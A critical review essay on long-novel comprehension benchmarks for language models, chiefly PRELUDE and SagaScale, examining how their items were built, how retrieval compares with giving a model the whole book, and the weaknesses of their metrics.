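People who knew the novels sorted the back-stories into five types. The model only has to give the two-way answer.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, local | One detail in the book rules it out | Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born in London (the book says Cambridge) |
| Contradiction, global (plot) | It makes part of the plot or a character's motives unreasonable | Faria studies Indian medicine in Goa |
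| Contradiction, global (tone) | It fits the plot but not the style of the book | A general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns magic that speeds up his marches |
| Consistent, core | It fills a gap in the story | Sirius Black, from the Harry Potter books, mixes with Muggles to annoy his parents |
| Consistent, irrelevant | It is a harmless side story | Faria deciphers an alchemist's manuscript |

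In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the hero meets Faria, a learned priest, in prison. In one back-story, Faria joins the Jesuits, goes to Goa and secretly studies an ancient medical text, the *Charaka Samhita*, which prepares him for his "later expertise in toxicology". This back-story counts as a contradiction because Faria never shows such expertise in the novel and doesn't speak Hindi. In another, he enters the University of Bologna at 12 to study theology and chemistry, and amazes scholars by breaking the ciphers in a 15th-century manuscript. The novel doesn't mention this either, but it suits a learned man, so it counts as consistent.

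The two verdicts are defensible, since only the first back-story assumes something about the later Faria that the book does not support. But the difference between the two back-stories is small, and one reason given for the first verdict, that Faria doesn't know Hindi, is poor because the *Charaka Samhita* is in Sanskrit.

A third Faria item takes several steps. The reader has to work out that Napoleon was still emperor when Faria was arrested, and combine this with the fact that the Bourbon Restoration removed Napoleon from power.

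### How the items were made

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, wrote the back-stories from memory. Each model received the names of the book and the character, with instructions to outline the character's earlier life without contradicting the original. Each bullet point in the outline became one item. The benchmark has 795 items about 13 novels, 319 on books in English and 476 on books in Chinese.

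The prompt asked for stories consistent with the book, but the annotators found contradictions in 361 of the 795 items (45%). Most of these contradictions are therefore unintended model errors, which should make them less artificial than details that someone changed on purpose.

Four annotators who had read their books several times labelled the items, spending about ten minutes on each. They followed three rules to limit disputes. They considered only the original novel, not films or the real lives of historical figures. They assumed that nothing happens between the back-story and the start of the book, so they could not invent an event to resolve a contradiction. They also treated whatever a character says as true unless the novel later shows it to be a lie.

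After training, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.78. If they chose each of the two answers about as often as it appears in the final labels, two annotators agreed on roughly 89% of the items. That is good for literary judgments, but informed readers still differed on about one item in nine.

Yu and colleagues also report that 88% of the items need evidence from several parts of the book. This figure matches the share of items that aren't local contradictions (701 of 795), so it probably comes from the labels and not from a separate count of the passages each item needs. Most of the 701 are consistent back-stories. Confirming that a back-story is consistent in principle requires the whole novel, because a contradiction could be anywhere, but a model can also answer "consistent" because it noticed nothing wrong. Among the contradictions, where a reader has to find something, 74% are global.

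### Five requirements for a long-text test

Yu and colleagues argue that a good test of long-text understanding should meet five requirements, and they rate PRELUDE and four earlier benchmarks on each. They used about 100 questions per benchmark and, for most measures, GPT-4o:

- **Memory shouldn't be enough.** GPT-4o answers without the book. The rating is the share of the distance between chance and human performance that it fails to cover.
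- **The evidence should be scattered.** GPT-4o answers from 20 retrieved passages, then from only the best one. The rating is the share of its lead over chance that it loses.
- **The reasoning should be deep.** A model trained for reasoning, QwQ-32B, and a smaller ordinary one, Qwen2.5 7B, receive the same 20 passages. The rating is the share of the stronger model's lead over chance that the weaker one lacks.
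- **People should beat machines.** This uses the same formula as the memory rating, but with the best score that a model reached in the memory and summary tests.
- **Summaries shouldn't be enough.** The rating is the relative gain from reading original passages instead of summaries of the same total length.

| Requirement | NarrativeQA | DetectiveQA | NoCha, public sample | ∞Bench | PRELUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
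| Memory | 49.3 | 63.1 | 35.8 | 30.7 | 81.3 |
| Scattered evidence | 10.6 | 37.4 | 68.9 | 1.7 | 66.7 |
| Depth of reasoning | 52.1 | 22.1 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 66.7 |
| People ahead of machines | 49.3 | 24.0 | 35.8 | 22.7 | 65.6 |
| More than summaries | −11.8 | 0.3 | −7.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

PRELUDE ranks first on three of the five requirements and second on the other two. The requirements are reasonable, but the ratings are much less convincing.

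Several of the depth ratings divide one small number by another. On PRELUDE, QwQ-32B scored 56% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 52%, where chance is 50%. The depth rating is therefore (56 − 52) ÷ (56 − 50), or 67%. If Qwen2.5 7B had answered two more of the 100 items correctly, the rating would have been 33%, and with two fewer it would have been 100%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure means little when neither model is clearly above chance, but say this isn't the case here. But someone flipping a coin would get at least 56 of 100 items right about one time in seven.

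The ratings aren't independent either. For NarrativeQA and NoCha, the best machine score is GPT-4o's score from memory, so the first and fourth rows both use that number. A benchmark also rates higher on both rows when GPT-4o does badly on it for any reason, including giving the same answer too often. The NoCha sample covers only classics, unlike the full benchmark.

The choice of model matters a lot too. GPT-4o's 56% without the book gives PRELUDE its memory rating of 81%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.7% without the book in the main experiments, which would give a rating of 42%. (A stronger model might lower the other benchmarks' ratings as well.)

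### Scores without a whole book

Yu and colleagues never gave a model a whole novel. In the closed-book control, the prompt contained five solved examples, the back-story, and the names of the book and the character. The retrieval setting added 40 passages of 500 tokens each, about 20,000 tokens in total. The books in their comparison of benchmarks averaged 408,000 tokens, so the passages amount to about 5% of a novel. Li, a member of the PRELUDE team, describes the task as starting from "the full text of a novel" in a 2026 conference poster, *Benchmarking Narrative Comprehension in Long-Context Large Language Models*, but the experiments listed there don't include a full-book run.

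A full-book run might not have produced higher scores. GPT-4o did best with about 20,000 tokens of retrieved text and got worse with more. Still, a benchmark needs a full-book run to show how well models understand long texts.

Three people who hadn't worked on the labels judged 100 of the items, choosing books they knew. The table shows their results and those of some models on the same items. The last column is the share of items with both a correct answer and sound reasoning, which the researchers checked by hand for some of the systems.

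| Who answered | Text available | Correct (%) | Correct with sound reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | The book | 82 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 68.7 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrieved passages | 63.3 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 65.0 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Retrieved passages | 66.0 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Retrieved passages | 66.3 | 47 |
| Qwen3 235B | Retrieved passages | 64.0 | 45 |
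| GPT-4o | None | 59.7 | – |
| GPT-4o | Retrieved passages | 62.0 | – |
| OpenAI Deep Research | The web | 63 | 51 |

The published F1 scores for the two answers imply that between 54 and 62 of the 100 back-stories contradict their books, so a system that always answered "contradict" would score between 54% and 62%, rather than 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro with retrieved passages did only slightly better.

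The same F1 scores show that people's whole lead over the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro without any text, came from recognising back-stories that fit. People correctly accepted about 35 of these, while Gemini accepted only about 17. Gemini was slightly better at spotting back-stories that didn't fit, correctly rejecting about 52 compared with about 47 for people.

### How retrieval changed the answers

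On all 795 items, retrieval made little difference to accuracy but a large difference to which answer the models preferred. The following percentages are calculated from the published F1 scores and the results for each book:

| Model | Text | All items correct (%) | Contradictions rejected (%) | Consistent stories accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 61 | 36 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | Retrieved passages | 62 | 74 | 53 |
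| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 63 | 47 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Retrieved passages | 61 | 88 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 66 | 84 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Retrieved passages | 62 | 88 | 40 |

Retrieval nearly doubled DeepSeek-R1's score on the contradictions, but R1 also rejected far more of the back-stories that fit, and its overall accuracy fell. The contradiction score alone would therefore overstate how much retrieval helped. Averaging the last two columns removes most of the effect of a model's lean toward one answer. By that measure, retrieval raised GPT-4o's score by about four or five points, barely changed R1's, and lowered Gemini's by about three.

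An invented back-story for Murong Bo, a character in Louis Cha's martial arts novel *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, shows how retrieved passages can mislead a model. In it, his dying mother gives him a bloodstained pendant and urges him to hate the ruling dynasty. A model with retrieved passages rejected this as having no basis in the text, because the family's political ambitions pass from father to son. In a flashback in the novel, however, his mother trains him harshly to become a ruler. The model evidently didn't recognise the child in that scene as Murong Bo and relied on a more prominent passage.

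Invented events don't appear in the book, so a model that treats an event's absence as a contradiction will reject nearly every back-story. Without passages from the book, a model has less to compare the back-story with, and GPT-4o and R1 tended to accept it.

### New back-stories about famous novels

Yu and colleagues argue that PRELUDE limits memorisation because its back-stories are new and can't be in any model's training data. This prevents a model from recalling the answers, but the model may still have memorised the novels, many of which are famous, including *Rebecca*, *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Four of the 13 novels, accounting for 262 of the items, are in the public domain. *FicSim* (2025), a dataset for comparing long stories, avoids public-domain literature because models may have memorised it.

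The retrieval setting doesn't exclude memory either. Its prompt states that the passages may be incomplete and instructs the model to also use its own knowledge of the book.

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best result on the 100 items without seeing any of the book's text, and adding passages lowered its score. PRELUDE therefore gives no evidence that the model understood any text it was given. It tests whether a model can reason about a novel it remembers, but a developer who wants to know whether a model can read an unfamiliar manuscript needs a different test.

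The training experiments suggest that the wording of the back-stories doesn't give the answers away, or at least not easily. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B on the 695 items outside the human study. If contradictory back-stories had a recognisable style, the model should have learned it, but its accuracy without the book fell from 55.7% to 53.3%. The researchers see this as a sign that models lack the necessary reasoning. The result also counts in the benchmark's favour and makes memory a more likely source of Gemini's score.

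PRELUDE may be easier for newer models because its contradictions are largely mistakes that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 made about the novels. A later model with better recall of the same books could spot them without being given the text.

The weak score of OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is less informative than Yu and colleagues suggest. They conclude from it that existing commentary on the novels isn't enough to solve the task. That may be true of finished analyses, but a model can still benefit from having absorbed the plot, characters and years of discussion in training.

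Using recent novels would help, as it does in NoCha. But the item writers would need a new method, because a model can't write a back-story from memory for a book that wasn't in its training data. Testers could give the model the text first or ask human readers to write the back-stories.

### Wrong reasons for the right answer

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 68.7% of items correctly without the book, but its reasoning was also sound on only 43% of items, so more than a third of its correct answers rested on faulty reasoning. For people, the gap between the two figures was only three points. The explanations in NoCha had the same problem, which DetectiveQA tried to measure with its step score.

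A back-story usually contains several details, but the model only has to label the whole thing consistent or contradictory. If the back-story really is contradictory, a model that objects to the wrong detail still gets full marks. In one written for *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the young warrior Taishi Ci rescues Wu Anguo, an officer from Beihai, who rewards him with a classic work on military strategy. The annotators rejected this because the novel portrays both men as fighters and never as strategists. A model also rejected it, but its stated reason was that Wu Anguo appears only at the battle of Hulao Pass and so couldn't have served in Beihai. In the novel, he fights in that battle on behalf of Beihai's forces.

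The results on consistent back-stories suggest how often this could happen. With retrieved passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 60% of them. If the labels are right, its objections to those were all mistaken. It probably makes mistaken objections about as easily to inconsistent back-stories, where a rejection is scored as correct.

Yu and colleagues don't report how often two checkers agreed about a model's reasoning, and a checker who has one contradiction in mind may overlook a different, valid one. The model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer. But a few disputed cases couldn't explain a gap of 28 to 36 points between people and the systems whose reasoning was checked.

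### Contradictions of tone

The most subjective items fit the plot but supposedly clash with the book's style. In the example from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a hermit teaches the general Xiahou Yuan magic that lets him march 1,000 *li* in six days. The annotators rejected this because the novel is largely realistic and "never depicts any general using magic". But the rebel leader Zhang Bao uses sorcery in battle, and the strategist Zhuge Liang calls up a wind before the Battle of Red Cliffs. A reader who remembers those scenes could reasonably call the back-story consistent, or still reject it because Xiahou Yuan isn't that sort of character.

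The published totals don't show how much such items affect the scores, because Yu and colleagues count contradictions of tone and of plot together, as 267 global contradictions. Reporting them separately would let testers leave out the contradictions of tone and see whether the gap between people and models remains.

Readers also disagree about characters and about what a fictional world allows. One back-story would make the Sweeper Monk in *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* about 120 years old when he appears. The annotators struggled to agree on this case, but the final label is "consistent" because other characters in the novel fight well past 100 and he is the most skilled of them all. In *Towards High-Level Semantic Intelligence*, a survey of how AI systems handle humour, metaphor and narrative, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe that such interpretations depend on a reader's knowledge,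 experience and cultural background. PRELUDE's four annotators and three test readers had similar backgrounds, so their agreement may overstate how many other readers would share their judgments.

### Later results

The newer scores come from work on search methods. In *Improving Multi-step RAG with Hypergraph-based Memory for Long-Context Complex Relational Modeling*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), three of whom had also worked on PRELUDE, tested a system that stores what it finds as groups of related facts. With GPT-4o, it scored 63.0% on 135 English PRELUDE items, compared with 60.0% for an ordinary search and 54.1% to 61.5% for five other methods. The lead over the ordinary search is four items, far too few to show that the new system is better. The researchers didn't give a model a whole book either.

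Zhou and colleagues also sorted 40 PRELUDE items by hand into those that a few directly relevant passages could often settle and those that required connecting several pieces of evidence. Their percentages are possible only if each group had 20 items. If the 40 were a random sample, the even split would suggest that about half of PRELUDE's items need only local evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the 88% figure. But their percentages for 40 NoCha items also require an even split, so they may have chosen equal numbers on purpose.

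All of these scores come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't indicate how well models from late 2026 would do, with or without the book.

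## SagaScale: giving a model the whole novel or letting it search

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a model the whole novel with letting it search for the relevant parts. The published PRELUDE experiments can't show which works better because they never gave a model a whole novel. *SagaScale* asked models 1,124 questions about 103 novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. The models answered after one search, after several searches, or with the whole book in the context window.

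### Questions built from Wikipedia pages

NarrativeQA's writers saw only plot summaries, and the model that wrote NovelHopQA's questions saw only a few paragraphs. SagaScale's question writer, DeepSeek-R1, had both. The procedure is automatic:

1. A program splits each novel's Wikipedia page into sections. (Chinese novels use Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia.) A language model discards sections on criticism, adaptations or the author.
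2. A model breaks each remaining section into summaries of one or two sentences. For each summary, a search finds the three most relevant passages in the book.
3. DeepSeek-R1 reads the section and the three passages and writes questions with short answers. Each question should draw on several passages, or on different parts of one passage.

This produced 11,584 questions, and three filters removed 90% of them. First, GPT-4o searched the web for each answer and kept the question only if it could confirm the answer. Next, a program counted Google results for each question's keywords and dropped the questions with few results. It dropped one about which direction travellers take to a valley in William Morris's *The Roots of the Mountains*, but kept one about how many children Dr. Holmes has in *Mrs. Dalloway*. The last filter, which removed the most questions, dropped any that at least one of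 four leading models of 2025 answered correctly without the book.

In a closed-book control on the remaining questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 11.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4%, although it was one of the four filtering models and had missed all of these questions the first time. So a model that fails to recall an answer once may still recall it on another try. Newer models can also learn the answers from the web pages used to confirm them.

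Du, Hu and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand. They judged all of them answerable from the book and 95 fully correct, so a perfect reader might lose about five points.

The English novels average over 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones over 320,000, at least twice the NoCha average. Only 20 of the 103 novels fit in a 128,000-token window. The paper puts 21 novels above 512,000 tokens, but its list contains only eight that long, and its counts match a cutoff of about 384,000. The longest novel, *Les Misérables*, has 808,272 tokens.

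### Three ways to use the book

For the single search, a program cuts the novel into 512-token passages. A small neural network converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the language model receives the three passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Together they total about 1,500 tokens, less than 1% of a typical SagaScale novel. The model can answer or reply that the passages aren't enough.

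With repeated search, the model writes its own queries. After each search, it reads three passages and either answers or searches again, up to a total of eight searches. It therefore reads at most about 12,300 tokens, or 5% of a typical novel. A model that chooses its own next steps is called an agent.

In the full-book setting, the model receives the entire novel and the question together. If the book doesn't fit in the model's context window, the answer counts as wrong. This rule lowered the average full-book score to 27.7%, so the fairest comparison is between models with million-token windows, which could fit every book. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its grades closely matched human grades on a sample of 100 (a kappa of 0.92).

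| Model | No book (%) | One search (%) | Repeated search (%) | Whole book (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 5.2 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.4 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 5.8 | 43.5 | 52.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.8 | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 |

The first four models scored 21 to 30 points higher with the whole book than with a single search, and repeated search gave them between a quarter and two fifths of that gain. GPT-4.1 mini gained almost nothing from either the whole book or repeated search, so a novel can fit in a model's context window without the model being able to make much use of it.

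Search was also less accurate on longer books. With a single search, accuracy across all the books was 6.8 points lower than on the shortest ones, and with repeated search it was 5.5 points lower. A longer novel has more passages that resemble the right one. Among the models that read whole books, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was about equally accurate at every length.

### Answers lost to formatting

Models with smaller windows can be compared only on the books that fit. On those, several seemed to do worse with the whole book than with repeated search. But the models had to mark their final answer in a set format, and with a whole novel in the window some of them often failed to do so. The last column estimates their accuracy on the replies that a program could read:

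| Model | Repeated search (%) | Whole book (%) | Unreadable replies (%) | Whole book, readable replies only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 64.8 | 74.3 | 1.4 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 53.5 | 65.9 | 2.3 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 63.1 | 53.8 | 26.7 | 73 |
| o1 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 31.1 | 75 |
| o4-mini | 64.1 | 49.5 | 15.2 | 58 |

When only readable replies are counted, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about ten points higher with the whole book than with repeated search, while o4-mini still scored lower with the whole book. Du, Hu and colleagues point out that forgetting an instruction after 150,000 tokens is a real weakness, but it is different from failing to understand the novel.

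### Knowing when to stop searching

Repeated search helped some models much more than others, and DeepSeek-R1 even fell from 48.8% to 40.3%. Du, Hu and colleagues suggest that overconfident models stop searching too soon. Suppose that each search leads to a right answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *e*, and that otherwise the model searches again. If it can search forever, its final accuracy is

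*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)*a* + (1 − *a* − *e*)²*a* + … = *a* ÷ (*a* + *e*)

When a model can search only once, a wrong answer is no worse than declining to answer, but when it can search many times, answering wrongly ends its attempt at a question it might have got right after more searches.

After one search, Claude Opus 4 with reasoning answered 47.6% of the questions correctly and about 7% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-4.1 mini answered slightly more correctly (48.8%) but got about 32% wrong. The formula predicts that with repeated search Opus would score 88% and mini 60%, but they scored 64.8% and 50.1%. It ranks the two models correctly but overestimates both scores, partly because it assumes that every search is equally likely to succeed, when the questions left after the first search are harder.

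### What a good score from a few passages means

With three passages, every model, strong or weak, answered between 43.5% and 52.3% of the questions correctly. On two thirds of the questions, the models were either all correct or all incorrect. Accuracy evidently depended mostly on whether the search found the right passages. When it did, even a weak model could usually answer, which suggests that many of the questions can be answered from a small part of the novel.

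The way the questions were made encourages this. DeepSeek-R1 wrote each one after reading three passages that a search had found, and the test then lets a model search for three passages. One of the printed examples asks what event lets Toad escape after he confesses to an engine driver. The answer, "passing through a tunnel", comes from a single scene. (The paper attributes it to *Oliver Twist*, but Toad is in *The Wind in the Willows*.)

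Still, later searches sometimes found evidence that the first had missed. Of the questions that no model could answer after one search, 72.6% were answered by at least one model using repeated search, though this measure is generous because many models tried each question. In the made-up mystery of the locked desk, a search for the desk and its key misses the card game. A model that retrieves the passage about the doctor standing at the open desk could then find the game by searching for the doctor and the sister. To do that, it has to identify what the first passages leave unexplained.

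Testers could separate these explanations by giving a model just the three passages that DeepSeek-R1 saw. If it answered nearly everything, the questions would be local and the hard part would be finding the passages. Even then, a high score with search would be evidence that a model can look things up in a novel, but not that it can follow one from beginning to end.

### Search systems from 2026

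Newer search systems often beat a model that has the book in its context window, but these comparisons can mislead. Three of these systems have results on the benchmarks covered so far.

In Storyline Trees, Ou and Lapata have a model divide each chapter into scenes and arrange them under an outline of the plot. To answer a question, the model fetches 20 scenes, consults the outline, and can fetch more scenes up to ten times.

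*PonsRAG* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one index of characters and another of events, and links them. A question about whether one character truly loves another can then retrieve both a character's traits and the scenes that reveal them. In one test, GPT-4o-mini received only about 1,200 tokens per question.

MEMENTO is the trained Qwen3-8B model from Zhang, Hwang and colleagues. In the table, the much larger GLM-5.3 uses MEMENTO's search tools.

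| Search system | Answering model | Test | Measure | Book in context | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storyline Trees | Qwen3 235B | NovelQA | Accuracy, model judge | 51.8 | 60.3 |
| PonsRAG | GPT-4o-mini | ∞Bench, multiple choice | Accuracy | 30.6 | 77.7 |
| PonsRAG | GPT-4o-mini | NarrativeQA | F1 | 27.3 | 31.2 |
| PonsRAG | GPT-4o-mini | NoCha, public sample | Accuracy on single claims | 60.3 | 72.2 |
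| MEMENTO's tools | GLM-5.3 | NovelQA | Accuracy, model judge | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| MEMENTO's tools | GLM-5.3 | LiteraryQA | Accuracy, model judge | 76.6 | 71.2 |
| MEMENTO's tools | GLM-5.3 | SagaScale, 37 questions | Accuracy, model judge | 75.7 | 91.9 |

Search has its largest lead where the full-book run scores lowest. With the full book, GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6% on the ∞Bench novels, barely above guessing. It is a small model from 2024 with a window of 128,000 tokens, and these novels average 194,000, so it often received only part of the book.

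GLM-5.3 allows a fairer comparison because it has a million-token window. Search tied with the whole book on NovelQA and lost on LiteraryQA. It won on SagaScale by six answers, but there were only 37 questions. Over all 4,708 test questions, including those from NovelHopQA, the model scored 74.3% with the whole book and 69.3% with search.

PonsRAG's NoCha score can't be compared with those on NoCha's leaderboard. Karpinska and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the model labels both claims correctly, while Zhao and colleagues scored the 126 public claims one by one. PonsRAG labeled 72.2% of single claims correctly, so its pair accuracy could be between 44% and 72%. GPT-4o labeled more of the same claims correctly without any text, so the sample provides little evidence about search.

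PonsRAG scored 72.2% on NoCha in both comparisons, so the results don't show the boost that the paper credits to repeated searching. The paper bases that claim on PonsRAG's relative lead over the next best system, which grew from 5.8% to 13.8% only because the best rival in the second comparison was weaker.

Storyline Trees and PonsRAG both need more than a small part of a novel, because they have a language model process the entire book before anyone asks a question. MEMENTO comes closer to answering from a part, since it searches the raw text and never holds more than about 20,000 tokens at once. It averaged 67.8% over the four benchmarks. Running the whole test cost $48, compared with $1,270 for GLM-5.3 with whole books.

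Search seems to help most with finding a single scene. Ou and Lapata used the smaller of their two models to compare their system with Tree of Agents, which divides a book among several copies of a model. Their system scored 66.3% on NovelQA's single-hop questions, compared with 57.1% for Tree of Agents, but both scored about 30% on multi-hop questions. Many of the multi-hop questions are about how often something happens, and an outline doesn't help much with counting. Retrieving more text didn't help either. One search that fetched 200 scenes, roughly half of an average novel, scored 49.8%, the same as one that fetched 20.

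A correct answer found by searching can also rest on poor reasoning, as with NoCha's explanations. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues print a run in which their model is asked where Josiah, a character in *Beyond the Rocks*, travels after his health improves. It first answers New York, wrongly and with low confidence, then returns to its notes, searches again and gives the correct answer, Paris. But it chose Paris largely by guessing what the question's writer had in mind, and its notes list the wrong author for the novel.

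Another 2026 system tied with ordinary search on NovelQA. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) reports that the system matched a model given the full text on QuALITY, a test with much shorter texts, but the system has not yet been compared with a model given whole books.

### When "NarrativeQA" means finding the right book

Some leaderboards for search methods list a task called NarrativeQA that requires finding the story a question is about, not answering the question. *LongEmbed* (2024) introduced this version, using questions from NarrativeQA. Hakari-Bench's *NanoLongEmbed / NanoNarrativeQA* uses 200 questions and 355 books, plays and film scripts.

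BM25, the word-matching method tried on NoCha, puts the right story in its top ten for 84.5% of the questions, compared with 2.8% for ten stories picked at random. The task is easy for word matching because many questions contain a distinctive name. For example, one is about what Mrs. Lovett reveals to Todd, and few of the 355 stories mention both. A method that compares meanings, and represents each book as a single list of numbers, reached only 43%, probably because one scene has little influence on a list that summarizes 300,000 characters of text.

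This recall figure measures whether a search finds the right book, not whether it finds the passage a model needs to answer the question, such as the scene where Mrs. Lovett talks to Todd. Names help much less inside a novel, because the main characters appear on most pages. For one novel in *SitEmb-v1.5*, a search found 42.6% of the relevant passages in its top ten results and 66.5% in its top fifty.

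### Which chapters models draw on

SagaScale shows that strong models benefit from having the whole book, but not whether they use all of it. To investigate this, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 public-domain novels that have plot summaries on Wikipedia, both from the full text and from only the title and author. Another model then matched every sentence in the summaries to the chapters it described.

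| Summary written by | Chapters not mentioned (%) | Average position in the novel (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 0.54 |
| Models with the full text | 27 | 0.57 |
| Models with only the title and author | 42 | 0.53 |

The models covered many more chapters when they had the text, so they didn't rely only on memory. But having the text also made their summaries focus more on the ending. People's summaries drew fairly evenly on the whole novel, while most models' summaries drew disproportionately on the last part. The average shift towards the end was small, about 3% of a novel's length, but it also occurred in larger models. GPT-5.4 skipped fewer chapters than people did, but its summaries still favoured the end.

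A model may have read a chapter that its summary leaves out. People leave out a fifth of the chapters too, and the models generally wrote shorter summaries, which have less room for detail. The matching program also makes errors, with an F1 of 80 out of 100 on four novels that two experts had matched by hand.

Hicke and colleagues also measured attention in one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised those four novels. Attention is the weight that a model gives to each part of its input when it produces the next word. For an average of 63% of summary sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one that the sentence described. Across prompts, the figure was at least 86% for *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, and at most 33% for *Rookwood*, which has 51. A match is less likely by chance when there are more chapters, but the drop is also consistent with this model having trouble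 finding the relevant part of a longer book.

SagaScale's questions start from the same kind of Wikipedia page as the human summaries. If those pages also skip about a fifth of the chapters, a model could ignore those chapters and lose few marks.
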